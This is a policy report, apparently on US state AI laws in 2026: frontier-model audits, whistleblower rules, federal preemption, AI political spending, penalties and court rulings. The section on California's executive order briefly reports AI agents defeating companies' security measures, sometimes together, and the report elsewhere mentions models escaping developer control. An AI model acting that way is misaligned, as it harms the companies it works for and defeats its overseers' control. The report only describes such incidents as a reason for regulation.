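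Other thresholds also have problems. A Michigan bill, HB 4668, would cover any company that spent at least $100 million in the past year and $5 million on a single model, according to the Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow*. The bill would cover efficient models from rich companies, but also models that pose little danger. OpenAI's chief scientist has proposed limits based partly on pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Kaplan objects that this measure ignores reinforcement learning, which teaches models to write code and solve science problems. Testing each model for dangerous abilities would be more direct, but a developer could not know before training whether the law would apply.

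### What can an audit establish?

Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the Illinois law as a move from disclosure to independent verification. However, the audit checks whether a company is keeping its own promises and does much less to assess whether those promises are good enough.

Suppose a developer's framework promises to test every new model for help with biological weapons and to add safeguards to any model that scores above 60%. A model scores 65%, and the company releases it without the safeguards. An auditor who sees the test records should find the violation, and the state could fine the company for breaking its own framework. But if the company had set its limit at 95%, the same release would have complied. The auditor could recommend better compliance procedures but could not order a lower limit.

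Even this limited check is useful, because a framework that nobody inspects can become a marketing document, and employees are more likely to keep proper test records if they expect someone to read them. The auditor must also assess the company's internal controls, including whether the senior staff in charge of safety have real authority.

The auditor can see all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of published documents. The company can require the auditor to work on its premises and can restrict note-taking and copying. Within 30 days of receiving the auditor's report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy. Even the state is entitled only to a redacted version. If the redactions cover the most serious findings, the public will learn little.

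Anthropic has proposed closer scrutiny than this. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* says the company plans to embed outside evaluators with access comparable to that of its internal risk assessment teams, so they would see problems as they happened rather than once a year. The plan is voluntary, so Anthropic could end it at any time.

### Who is qualified to audit?

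Illinois requires an auditor to have demonstrated competence and experience working with experts in frontier model safety. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee cannot depend on the result. But the developer still chooses and pays the auditor, who may hope to be hired again. Financial auditing has the same conflict of interest, but detailed professional standards limit the damage. The act requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards", but safety audits of frontier models have no standards as settled as those in finance.

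In September, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813, which sets up a system for recognizing independent verification organizations (IVOs), private bodies that assess AI models and systems for safety risks. He also signed AB 1405, which creates a state registry of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence, transparency and integrity.

Neither of California's two laws requires a frontier developer to have a model examined. As de Boer points out in *California Just Passed Two Major AI Laws*, no models are audited under them yet. Illinois does require audits, but it doesn't license the auditors. California will register auditors, and a developer could reasonably satisfy Illinois by hiring one from California's list. However, California's registry need not be fully running until January 2029, a year after the Illinois requirement begins.

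An IVO is also supposed to look for risks in the model itself and recommend how to reduce them, which the Illinois audit mostly does not cover. This work requires people who can test for dangerous abilities as well as read compliance records. Few organizations can do both, and most experts in this kind of testing have probably worked for a leading developer or been paid by one. Strict independence rules will therefore shrink the already small pool of qualified people at first.

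### Whistleblowers

Employees may know about tests that an auditor would miss, because audits depend heavily on a company's written records. Illinois's frontier act protects employees responsible for handling critical safety risks if they report a violation of the act, or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, to state or federal authorities or to the appropriate people inside the company. Other staff can rely on the state's general whistleblower law. The frontier act does not list journalists among the recipients of protected reports.

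Large developers must also provide an internal channel for anonymous reports and give each person who makes a report monthly updates. Directors and officers must see the reports at least quarterly, except reports that accuse them personally. California's SB 53 contains similar protections.

Connecticut's SB 5 took only this part of the template, so it should not count as a fourth law of the same kind. Its protection is also less useful alone, because an Illinois employee can compare the company's conduct with a published, legally binding framework, while a Connecticut employee has no such document under SB 5.

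### Federal equivalence and OpenAI's support

All three laws include provisions in case Congress or a federal agency sets similar rules. According to Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* (2026), a state agency first identifies a federal standard at least roughly as strict as the state's. A developer can then declare that it will follow the federal standard instead. If it violates that standard, it breaks state law, so the state keeps some power to enforce rules it didn't write.

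Morrison Foerster calls the Illinois clause broader because it extends to frameworks and audits. The clause is also harder to use, because Illinois can recognize a federal standard only if it has equivalent incident reporting, treats catastrophic risk equivalently and requires independent audits. A federal law with strong incident reporting but no audits would not qualify in Illinois, though it could replace incident reports to California and New York.

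These clauses make it easier to argue that state and federal rules can coexist, which weakens the case that a federal law displaces the state laws by implication. They would not protect the state laws if Congress expressly displaced them.

*America's Toughest AI Safety Law Just Passed in Illinois* (da Costa) reports that OpenAI, which opposed California's SB 1047 in 2024, backed Illinois's SB 315 even though industry trade groups fought it. The most likely reason is that SB 315 added fairly little to what OpenAI already had to do. California already required a framework and incident reports, New York was about to, and Illinois used nearly the same definitions. SB 1047 was much more demanding and would have required developers to be able to shut their models down. A company that wants one national standard also has reason to support states that copy one another and promise to accept an equivalent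 federal rule.

OpenAI did not get protection from lawsuits in return. Another bill, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), would have shielded a developer from liability for critical harms it did not cause intentionally or recklessly, if it published a safety protocol and a transparency report. Senator Bill Cunningham introduced that bill in February and later co-sponsored SB 315, which has no such shield.

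### California after the AI agent incidents

On September 18, California Governor Newsom issued *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), which cited AI agents that had defeated companies' security measures, sometimes by working together, and attempts to make biological weapons with AI. The order presents these revelations as the background to the two auditing laws as well. Most of them came after Illinois legislators had voted, so they help explain California's autumn measures but not SB 315.

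Newsom's order directed agencies to speed up work on both auditing laws and convened experts to recommend further changes. It also revived the idea of a "kill switch" for shutting down a dangerous model, which was in the bill he had vetoed two years earlier (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*).

The recommendations came out on November 18. According to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), they would have the state set minimum safety standards and require independent testing during training, development and deployment. The state could order an emergency shutdown and limit recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input. Developers would also have to report more kinds of incidents, which could close some gaps in the current definition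 of an incident.

Most of these proposals would need legislation before they could bind companies. Newsom leaves office in January 2027, so his successor and the next legislature will largely decide whether to adopt them. If they do, California will do more than ask developers to follow their own plans.

### Too weak or too much?

Critics who want stricter rules say the states gave up too much to industry. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reported that SB 53 lost safety and liability provisions after lobbying by technology companies. Legislators dropped audits, raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million, and excluded models below the computation threshold. That exclusion looks worse now than in 2025, given what Anthropic has disclosed.

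Critics on the other side worry about the cost of differing rules. The Reason Foundation wants states to keep their definitions narrow and aligned, and warns that compliance will become much harder if five or ten more states adopt their own. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) already describes an emerging patchwork. Illinois mostly avoided this problem by copying earlier state laws, and it barred its cities from regulating frontier models separately. Its audit requirement adds a real cost, but only for companies with more than $500 million in revenue.

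The best argument for starting with disclosure is that nobody yet knows which detailed rules would work. Ziosi (2026) writes in *Trust but Verify* that acting too early can lock in bad policies, but waiting can leave the public exposed. SB 53 is meant to produce evidence for better laws later. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) also calls mandated transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can.

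That argument depends on the laws producing the evidence. If they miss many advanced models and most incidents, legislators will learn too little from them, and the case for waiting weakens. Lowering the computation threshold and widening the definition of an incident would produce more evidence without requiring legislators to decide how safe a model must be.

### Are these laws about harmful uses?

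The frontier laws do not fit the midyear review's description of laws aimed at harmful uses very well. SB 315 applies based on how a company trained a model and how much money it earned, whereas a ban on nudification tools applies to a particular use of AI. SB 315's framework must also address risks that can arise before any customer has used the model.

Part of the definition of catastrophic risk covers uses of a model, such as getting help to build a weapon. But a model that escapes its developer's control may cause harm that no user wanted. Building a biological weapon is already a crime, so another ban on that use would add little. Often only the developer can make the model refuse to help, and it has to do so before release.

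The laws also do not focus on the most likely harms. A catastrophe that kills more than 50 people is probably much less likely in a given year than a biased hiring decision or a fake nude image of a student, both of which happen often. The argument for regulating catastrophic risks is that one failure could hurt many people and a court could do little for them afterward.

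## Did federal opposition slow the states or steer them towards narrower laws?

Federal opposition probably helped kill a few AI bills in Republican states, but there is no good evidence that it slowed the states as a whole. It may have steered some legislators toward child safety and other subjects that the White House had promised to leave alone. However, states began turning to narrower laws before President Donald Trump's executive order of December 2025, and other explanations fit that shift at least as well.

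### What Washington tried

| Date | Federal measure | Intended effect on state laws | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | Moratorium proposed in the Senate | Stop states from regulating AI | The Senate rejected it |
| December 11, 2025 | Executive Order 14365 | Challenge state laws in court and withhold broadband money | In force, with no court ruling against a state law |
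| March 20, 2026 | White House legislative framework | Persuade Congress to override state laws | Congress has not enacted it |
| June 4, 2026 | Great American AI Act, a draft bill | Bar state laws on AI development for three years | Not enacted |
| July 1, 2026 | Federal Trade Commission (FTC) policy statement | Treat laws like Colorado's 2024 act as preempted | Still a proposal |
| Later in 2026 | FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | Bar some new state duties on AI developers | Pending, and one sponsor wants to protect stricter state laws |

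Brennen writes that a group of Republican senators proposed the 2025 moratorium as part of a budget bill. Similar proposals kept appearing after it failed. Weaver and Cease report in *2025's Most Notable State AG Activity By The Numbers* that 36 state attorneys general from both parties wrote to Congress that November to oppose any federal ban on state AI laws. Trump signed the executive order the next month.

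### Why an executive order can't void a state law

Under the Constitution, federal law overrides conflicting state law. Federal law here means the Constitution itself, treaties, acts of Congress and rules that Congress has authorized an agency to make. An executive order instructs federal agencies, and a president can't use one to claim a power over the states that neither the Constitution nor Congress has granted.

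Baker Botts' *March 2026 Federal Deadlines That Will Reshape the AI Regulatory Landscape* (2026) notes that the order does not itself preempt, repeal or invalidate any state AI law. According to the same firm's *Inside the DOJ's New AI Litigation Task Force*, a state law is blocked only after the Commerce Department refers it to the Justice Department, the Justice Department sues, and a court grants an injunction. Until then, companies must still comply with the state law.

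In July the FTC asked for comments on a policy statement under which a law like Colorado's 2024 act would be "impliedly preempted" where it conflicts with federal regulation, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026). Trump had claimed in his order that the act forced AI models to produce false results to avoid unequal outcomes. The FTC therefore seems to be arguing that a state cannot require something that federal law treats as deceiving consumers.

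A policy statement only explains how an agency reads the law, and courts can disagree with it. The privacy group EPIC told the FTC that the agency had no authority to preempt state law. Sequeira (2026), in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*, reported that the proposal also came too late to matter much in Colorado, which had already repealed the act.

### Did the task force act?

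The attorney general created the AI Litigation Task Force on January 9, 2026, in the Justice Department memo *Artificial Intelligence Litigation Task Force* (2026). The task force's only job is to challenge state AI laws. It can argue that a law unconstitutionally regulates interstate commerce, that existing federal regulations preempt it, or that it is "otherwise unlawful". Baker Botts found that the task force had filed no lawsuits by around March.

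On April 24, the Justice Department moved to join xAI's lawsuit to block Colorado's AI act. Proskauer's *Federal Government Intervenes in Case Seeking to Invalidate Colorado AI Law* (2026) described the move as apparently the department's first attempt to invalidate a state AI law since the order. But ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) reported on June 14 that the White House had given no indication of going to court against a state's AI law, which was out of date if taken literally.

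It is unclear whether the task force was behind the Colorado filing, though it may well have worked on the case. Jenner & Block points out that the department's announcement did not mention the task force and that its complaint did not raise interstate commerce. The announcement quoted the heads of the Civil Division, which has a seat on the task force, and the Civil Rights Division, which the memo does not list as a member. The department joined a lawsuit that a company had started, and there is no sign that the task force has started one of its own.

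The administration can call Colorado a win in the sense that the provisions it attacked are gone. But the legislature replaced the act before any court had ruled, and the proposal to do so predated the lawsuit.

The department next took a milder step. On August 18 it filed a statement of interest in xAI's suit against Minnesota's ban on nudification tools, which let it comment without becoming a party. *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the department took no side on whether the judge should block the law but argued that the ban went further than federal law. *Trump DOJ sides with Elon Musk in fight against nudify ban* (Raw Story, 2026) quotes the department's example, an AI image of a shirtless man in a swimming pool, and reports that the filing cited the December order.

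The White House had said it would not target state laws that protect consumers and children. Minnesota's ban protects both, so the promise seems weaker than legislators may have assumed.

In November the Justice Department created another AI task force with a different job, coordinating the department's criminal and civil enforcement involving AI (Dille, 2026, *Justice Department creates new task force to police AI misuse*).

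### The broadband money

The order also threatened states' access to about $21 billion from the Broadband Equity, Access and Deployment program (BEAD), which pays states to extend internet service. The program did not need this money for its planned construction. According to POTs and PANs' *BEAD Non-deployment Complications*, the order told the Commerce Department to make states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for the money, as far as federal law allows.

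The department had until March 11 to list the onerous laws and set the funding conditions. Broadband Breakfast's *NTIA Needs More Time to Issue Guidance on Non-Deployment Funding, State AI Laws* (2026) reported that the agency that runs BEAD postponed its guidance on March 6. The department still had not published the list by April 29. *New BEAD*, a post on the telecommunications consultant's blog POTs and PANs, said the agency then let states use a small part of the money for more construction but still gave no guidance on the rest. As of mid-June, the White House had given no sign that it would withhold money from a state over its AI laws.

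These delays probably weakened the threat. States were waiting for the money whether or not they had passed AI laws, so legislatures saw no reward for holding back. In December 2025, 164 state legislators had asked the department to release the full amount, according to Community Networks' *BEAD ‘Non-Deployment’ Fund Guidance A No Show, Creating More Delays*.

Without a list, legislators could not tell which bills were safe, so even a vague threat could deter them. MultiState's *White House Campaign Against State AI Legislation Gains Momentum in 2026* (2026) reports that Virginia lawmakers held back on AI bills partly because of the threat to broadband money.

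### From a three-year freeze to a federal minimum

Only Congress can broadly preempt state AI laws. In its March framework, the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard" and protections for children, intellectual property and free speech. EPIC called the framework "light on protection and heavy on promotion of dangerous AI systems".

In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page draft of the Great American AI Act. It would have required large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks. In return, it would have barred states for three years from passing or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models," according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. That wording applies much more clearly to Illinois's SB 315 than to a ban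 on surveillance pricing, which regulates how a store uses software.

Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years, Sparks Revolt* (2026) reports that House Democrats rejected the draft within hours, although it required twice-yearly audits of the leading AI companies. Key Republicans also criticized it. A safety group said the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

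The same two representatives proposed the FRONTIER Act, which would bar states from placing new obligations on AI developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. States could still apply their general laws, protect minors, and regulate the companies and people who use AI.

In November, Trahan went further and called for "floor preemption", which would make the federal law a minimum and let stricter state laws stand. This can be hard to apply when a state law is stricter than the federal one on one duty and weaker on another. Illinois, for example, requires one audit a year and an incident report within 72 hours, while a federal law might require two audits a year but give developers 15 days to report. Congress would have to say whether to compare the laws as a whole or duty by duty, and who makes the comparison.

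### Did the pressure change what states did?

Brennen's midyear figures are the best evidence on whether federal opposition slowed the states. By July 1, ten fewer states had enacted an AI law than at the same point in 2025. However, states that held no session account for up to four of the ten, and California has since enacted AI laws.

Trump's opposition does not appear to have deterred Republican states more than Democratic ones. By July 1, 61% of the 23 states with Republican trifectas, or 14 states, had enacted an AI law, compared with 69% of those with Democratic trifectas. But three of the 23, Texas, Montana and North Dakota, had no regular session. Without them, the Republican rate is 14 out of 20, or 70%.

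Broadband money doesn't explain the pattern well either. If the threat worked, states with more money at stake should have been less likely to act. States with a new AI law did have less BEAD funding on average than states without one ($742 million against $921 million), but California alone accounts for about half of that gap. California now has a new law, and moving it into the first group changes the averages to about $780 million and $874 million. Brennen's article swaps these last two figures, but only the order given here is consistent with the earlier averages.

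Texas, which has the largest BEAD allocation and held no session, probably explains the rest. The averages also seem to cover each state's whole allocation, since across 50 states they add up to about $41 billion, roughly twice the amount under threat.

There is better evidence that federal policy influenced which subjects states chose. The December order listed child safety and data center infrastructure among the areas that federal law should not preempt, and states were active in both. Brennen thinks the exemptions may have reduced the order's chilling effect, but he expects that both subjects would have attracted attention anyway. Before the 2026 sessions, his center had predicted that companion chatbots would be the most active area.

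This evidence can't prove that federal opposition slowed the states or steered them towards narrower laws. The order applied to every state on the same day, so there are no unaffected states to compare with the rest. 2026 was also an election year with fewer legislative sessions, which may also have slowed lawmaking. The White House may have exempted child safety because it was already popular with legislators and voters, in which case that popularity explains both the exemption and the laws.

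On subjects outside the two exemptions, the evidence is mixed. Broad laws against algorithmic discrimination collapsed, and only Illinois passed a full new law on frontier models. But states passed more laws on pricing and health insurers. The Illinois bill had nearly unanimous support despite the administration's opposition to such laws. Its sponsor, Senator Mary Edly-Allen, described the state to the Associated Press as "pretty independent."

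Federal opposition had its clearest effects on individual bills. White House pressure on Republicans probably helped stop Utah's HB 286 and Florida's AI "bill of rights", though bills often fail without federal opposition.

### Other reasons for narrower laws

States had already turned from broad bills to narrower ones months before Trump signed the order, which is the strongest argument against giving it much credit for the shift.

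Colorado's experience explains much of the retreat. Legislators who wanted to copy its 2024 act had to defend a law that had never taken effect and about which Colorado's governor, Jared Polis, and attorney general, Phil Weiser, had both expressed reservations. The two warned that a "state-by-state patchwork" made it harder to build a strong technology sector. ABC News describes legislators returning with more targeted bills after governors had vetoed or derailed broader ones.

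Publicized harms explain which narrow subjects the states chose. Lawsuits over teenagers' deaths gave both parties a reason to regulate chatbots. In December 2025, 42 attorneys general demanded that 13 technology companies test their chatbots for safety. Florida's attorney general later sued OpenAI over alleged harms, Mondaq's *AI Reporter July 2026* (2026) reports, although the state's House had declined to pass an AI bill. Eight more states sued the company in October, according to Zweifel-Keegan. These cases don't explain why legislators dropped rules on hiring and housing, where victims of discrimination may never learn of it.

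Narrow laws spread faster because states could copy wording that other states had already enacted. Most of the 2026 chatbot laws built on laws that California and New York had passed a year earlier, and Illinois's frontier law borrowed its definitions from the same two states.

Lobbying seems to have weakened bills more than it decided their subjects. California's SB 53 lost its audit requirement, Maryland's pricing law gained exemptions for discounts, and New York's pricing bill lost its private right of action. The effects of lobbying are hard to separate from those of federal pressure, because some companies wanted both weaker state laws and federal preemption.

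States probably retreated from broad laws mostly because of Colorado's failure and industry opposition, and passed more narrow ones mostly because of publicized harms and imitation. Federal opposition gave legislators another reason to be cautious, especially Republicans considering a bill on the companies that build AI.

### Is a patchwork of state laws a problem?

The main argument for preemption is that AI products cross state borders. The memo that created the task force repeats Trump's complaint that states are creating "50 different regulatory regimes", which he says are hardest on startups. A national rule would also stop a few large states from setting policy for the rest of the country, whose residents have no vote in those states.

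The administration adds that slowing down AI companies would weaken the United States in its competition with China. To support this argument, it would need evidence that state laws slow companies down, but the memo doesn't estimate compliance costs. The evidence on these costs is mostly indirect, and the costs depend on how much the laws overlap.

Suppose it costs a startup $50,000 to comply with one state's chatbot law, and four-fifths of that work also counts in every other state. Complying with 12 such laws would cost $160,000, which is $50,000 for the first and $10,000 for each of the other 11. If none of the work carried over, the cost would be $600,000. These figures are invented to illustrate how counting state laws can greatly exaggerate the burden.

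The overlap is high for frontier models, lower for chatbots, and can be lower still for pricing, where a personal coupon that is legal in Maryland may be illegal in New Jersey.

The FRONTIER Act would do little for the startups in this argument. It would preempt state rules on risk transparency, audits and incident reporting, and most of those duties apply only to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue. States would mostly keep their differing rules on chatbots for minors and on the use of AI in hiring or pricing. The bill would therefore do most to create uniformity where states already agree most and companies can best afford to comply.

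The main argument against preemption is that Congress has passed nothing to replace the state laws. A freeze on its own would leave people with fewer protections, and three years is a long time in AI. State laws also let legislators learn from one another, as they did from Colorado's failure. Opponents of a ban on state laws do not necessarily oppose federal rules. A bipartisan group of 26 attorneys general asked Congress in September 2026 for a comprehensive framework on AI development (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Ellison calls on Congress to protect Americans from unchecked AI development*, 2026).

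National rules therefore make the most sense where they impose real duties. The case for them is strongest for frontier models, because a developer builds each model once and releases it everywhere, although the savings would be small. The case is weaker for insurance and housing, which states have long regulated.

### Money, elections and 2027

AI companies' political spending could deter legislators even if federal agencies did not. Leading the Future, a network of super PACs (political committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums), wants light regulation and a single set of national rules that overrides state laws. It launched in August 2025 with about $100 million, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). Its donors include the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg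 Brockman. Public First, a rival network backed by Anthropic, wants stronger safeguards.

State legislators had more reason to watch the June Democratic primary for a New York seat in Congress than any other race. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million opposing Alex Bores, who co-wrote New York's RAISE Act, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him.

Bores's loss is weak evidence that voters punish candidates for regulating AI, because the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety. A legislator could still reasonably conclude from the race that sponsoring an AI law brings rich opponents, though sponsoring one also brought Bores richer allies.

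The networks became more cautious after the primaries. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general election races by late October, and that campaign finance and industry observers saw this as a response to public anger over data centers and jobs. Leading the Future spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly on safe seats. The most it spent on a competitive race was $4.8 million, in support of Darline Graham, the Republican candidate for Senate in South Carolina. Her Democratic opponent, who had called her "Data Center Darline", won.

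Most Republicans whom either network backed in the closest races also lost. Democrats did well across the country, so AI may have had little to do with those losses. The ballot measures are a more direct sign of public opinion, and voters rejected AI data centers in 40 of 41. But a person can oppose a nearby data center because of electricity prices or noise and have no opinion on chatbot rules.

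The midterm results came too late to affect the summer's laws. They matter more for 2027, when Democrats will control both chambers of Congress. A broad ban on state AI laws is now less likely, but Trump can veto a strict federal law, and Democrats would need many Republican votes to override him. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects the patchwork of state laws to survive the midterms, though the elections could also bring a federal standard.

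Early plans for 2027 don't suggest that legislators feel deterred. In Colorado, Representative Javier Mabrey has promised to bring back the surveillance pricing bill that Polis vetoed, and California's expert group has recommended minimum safety standards for frontier models. But Democrats have majorities in both legislatures, so these plans don't show whether Republicans have become less wary of the White House. Texas will be a better test when its legislature returns in January, because the state passed a general AI act in 2025 and has the most broadband money of any state.

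## How are the new laws enforced, and do they survive in court?

States mostly leave enforcement to their attorneys general. About half of the main laws they enacted from May through August 2026 had not taken effect by early December. Courts have blocked several laws that restrict political deepfakes, but so far they have left in place laws that require companies to disclose facts. xAI says it turned off part of its image generator in Minnesota, which is the clearest sign that one of the new laws changed a product.

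### Penalties and start dates

| 2026 law | Who can sue | Maximum penalty per violation | Time to fix a violation first | In force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minnesota HF 1606, nudification tools | Attorney general; person depicted | $500,000; up to triple damages for the person depicted | None | August 1, 2026 |
| Maryland HB 895, grocery prices | The state | $10,000, then $25,000 | 45 days | October 1, 2026 |
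| Alabama SB 63, health insurers | The state | $5,000 | No fine for an isolated violation | October 1, 2026 |
| Colorado SB 189, automated decisions | Attorney general | $20,000 | 60 days, until 2030 | January 1, 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315, frontier models | Attorney general | $1 million, then $3 million | None | January 1, 2027; audits in 2028 |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended | The state | $1 million, then $3 million | None reported | January 1, 2027 |
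| Oregon SB 1546, chatbots | Users | Damages to the user | None reported | January 1, 2027 |
| New Jersey Fair Price Protection Act | Attorney general; shoppers | $50,000; the overcharge for shoppers, tripled if willful | None reported | August 1, 2027 |

How a state counts violations can matter more than the penalty for each one. Minnesota counts each use of a nudification tool as a separate violation. TechSpot reports that xAI calculated 100,000 images could cost a company $50 billion, or $500,000 per image. In Illinois, a developer that skips its yearly audit risks at most $1 million the first time, so three fake nude images could in theory cost more than a missing audit. Illinois can also charge a large developer $1,000 for each day it fails to register, according to the Illinois General Assembly's bill text.

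Colorado's maximum penalty comes from the state's general consumer protection law, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*. If an employer rejected 180 applicants without explaining the software's role, and a court counted each missing explanation as a separate violation, the maximum would be $3.6 million, or $20,000 per violation.

Giving companies time to fix a violation makes more sense for a missing notice, which they can add quickly, than for a decision that has already kept someone from getting an apartment. SB 189 partly addresses this by requiring a warning only if the attorney general thinks the company can still correct the problem.

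Most of these penalties were still theoretical in December. Here is where 13 of the main laws enacted from May through August stood:

| Status on December 5, 2026 | Laws |
|---|---|
| In force | Colorado HB 1195 (therapy), Maryland's political deepfake ban, Minnesota HF 1606, Missouri HB 2372 (therapy ads), Vermont H 816 (therapy) |
| Partly in force | Connecticut SB 5 (several subjects), Iowa HF 2635 (health insurers) |
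| Not yet in force | Colorado HB 1139 (health insurers), HB 1263 (chatbots) and SB 189; Connecticut's pricing rules; Illinois SB 315; New Jersey's pricing law |

Three of the six laws that had not taken effect are from Colorado, including HB 1263, which Governor Jared Polis signed on May 29, according to Digital Policy Alert. The list leaves out smaller laws, so Colorado's exact share doesn't mean much.

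### What private lawsuits change

If only the attorney general can sue, one office decides which violations to pursue, and that office also handles many other kinds of cases, such as price fixing and charity fraud. A private right of action gives private lawyers a financial reason to look for violations and gives plaintiffs a way to obtain the company's internal records.

Consumer advocates mainly argue that attorneys general don't have enough staff to enforce the laws. Colorado's budget for SB 189 supports their point because it pays for less than half of one employee. A company that knows this may reasonably expect that nobody will check its notices.

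Legal Examiner's *Illinois's New AI Law Won't Let You Sue Over AI Harm* makes a similar complaint about SB 315. Its headline is too broad, because someone injured in an AI-assisted attack could still sue the developer for negligence, though not simply for skipping an audit. Legislators added the clause on private suits in a late amendment, according to the local radio site Rewind 93.5.

Small companies worry about the cost of defending themselves, even when they have done little harm. If a chatbot startup with 20,000 users in California left out a notice that SB 243 requires, a lawyer could seek the law's minimum damages of $1,000 for each user, or $20 million in total. A court might find that most users suffered no injury, but the startup would have to pay its own lawyers to get that ruling, so it might settle instead. An attorney general, by contrast, could send a letter and close the matter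 once the startup added the notice.

Both sides have a good point, but about different violations. Private lawsuits work well for Minnesota's law, because the victim usually learns that the image exists and the harm to her is serious, but they work badly for paperwork duties. New Jersey's pricing law is a sensible compromise, since what a shopper can recover depends on how much the store overcharged.

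Private enforcement also makes a law harder to challenge in advance. A company normally blocks a state law by suing the official who enforces it. The Supreme Court's 2021 decision in *Whole Woman's Health v. Jackson* largely ruled out such suits for laws that no official enforces. Oregon's attorney general has no role under the state's chatbot law, so a chatbot company may have to wait until a user sues it to raise its constitutional objections.

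### Restricting speech and requiring it

The First Amendment limits a state's power both to restrict speech and to compel it, but courts apply different tests. A state that restricts speech because of its content must usually show that it has a compelling reason and that a narrower law would not work. The test is much easier to meet when a state requires a business to disclose plain facts about its own product. Under *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel*, a 1985 Supreme Court case, the disclosure must be reasonably related to a legitimate interest and not unduly burdensome.

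In August 2025, Judge John Mendez struck down two 2024 California laws in *Kohls v. Bonta*, a case brought by the maker of a parody video of Kamala Harris. AB 2839 banned materially deceptive content about candidates near an election, and Mendez found that it restricted too much protected political speech. AB 2655 required large platforms to remove or label such content. He found that it conflicted with Section 230, the federal law that shields platforms from liability for their users' posts. The rulings did not affect AB 2355, which requires political committees to label their own AI ads.

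A federal court also blocked Hawaii's law on deceptive election media after the satirical website The Babylon Bee challenged it. The law let people distribute such media with a disclaimer, but a disclaimer can undermine satire, and the requirement was not limited to paid ads.

On September 16, 2026, Judge Susan Watters barred state officials from enforcing Montana's law on AI deepfakes in campaign ads against Dan Bartel, a former Republican legislator, and a political committee whose ads he coordinates (Lutey, 2026, *Federal court blocks Montana’s AI campaign ad law*). She found their fear of prosecution legitimate because of complaints during the primary. The order protects only their ads, so it is narrower than the California rulings. But *Judge restricts enforcement of Montana law against AI 'deepfakes' in campaign ads* (Ambarian, 2026) describes the law as a disclosure requirement, which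 suggests that label rules are not automatically safe from legal challenge.

Maryland's new ban on political deepfakes looks the most vulnerable in court of the 2026 laws. It applies all year and covers even labeled deepfakes, so it restricts more speech than a law that only requires a disclaimer.

### Rulings on disclosure

States have done better defending commercial disclosure requirements. New York requires a store that sets prices from personal data to display "This price was set by an algorithm using your personal data". The National Retail Federation sued, arguing that the state was forcing stores to give customers a misleading warning. Judge Jed Rakoff applied the *Zauderer* test and dismissed the case in October 2025. The federation appealed to the Second Circuit. Connecticut's notice for raised prices uses nearly the same words, so a reversal would threaten it too.

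California's AB 2013 requires generative AI companies to publish a summary of their training data. xAI sued in December 2025, arguing that the law violated its free speech rights and would expose trade secrets. Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block the law, The American Bazaar reports. He rejected all three of xAI's constitutional theories at that stage but left the final decision for later, according to AI CERTs' *X.AI Court Case*.

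These two rulings should help Colorado defend the notices that SB 189 requires, because the name of a hiring tool and the data it used are plain facts. The frontier laws are harder to defend. Illinois, for example, will make developers publish their assessments of catastrophic risk, which involve judgment. In 2024 the Ninth Circuit blocked part of a California law that required social media companies to report how they defined categories such as hate speech and misinformation (*X Corp. v. Bonta*). A developer could argue that a risk assessment is closer to that kind of opinion than to a list of datasets. OpenAI supported SB 315 and is an unlikely plaintiff, but xAI has shown it is willing to sue.

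New York's chatbot law for minors, S 9051-B, directly restricts content. For example, it forbids a chatbot to present anything to a child as its own opinion. Courts have not settled how far the First Amendment protects a chatbot's output, and states have more freedom to protect children than adults. In *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025), the Supreme Court upheld age checks for pornography sites, which helps New York defend age checks for sexual chatbots but helps much less with the ban on opinions.

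### Minnesota's nudification ban

Minnesota's governor signed HF 1606, a ban on AI nudification, on May 7. xAI sued on July 27, five days before the law took effect. Judge Donovan Frank refused to block the law on July 31 and again on September 4 (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, *Judge again denies X.AI’s attempt to block Minnesota’s AI nudification ban*, 2026).

Neither decision settled whether the law is constitutional. When deciding whether to block a law early, a court considers the challenger's chance of winning, the risk of harm that money can't repair, the balance of harms and the public interest. Frank relied mainly on xAI's delay, reasoning that a company facing irreparable harm would have sued sooner. He called the constitutional issues "complex", according to MPR News' *Judge lets Minnesota enforce anti-nudification app law over xAI objection* (2026), and said he would examine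 them fully as the case went on. xAI has appealed to the Eighth Circuit.

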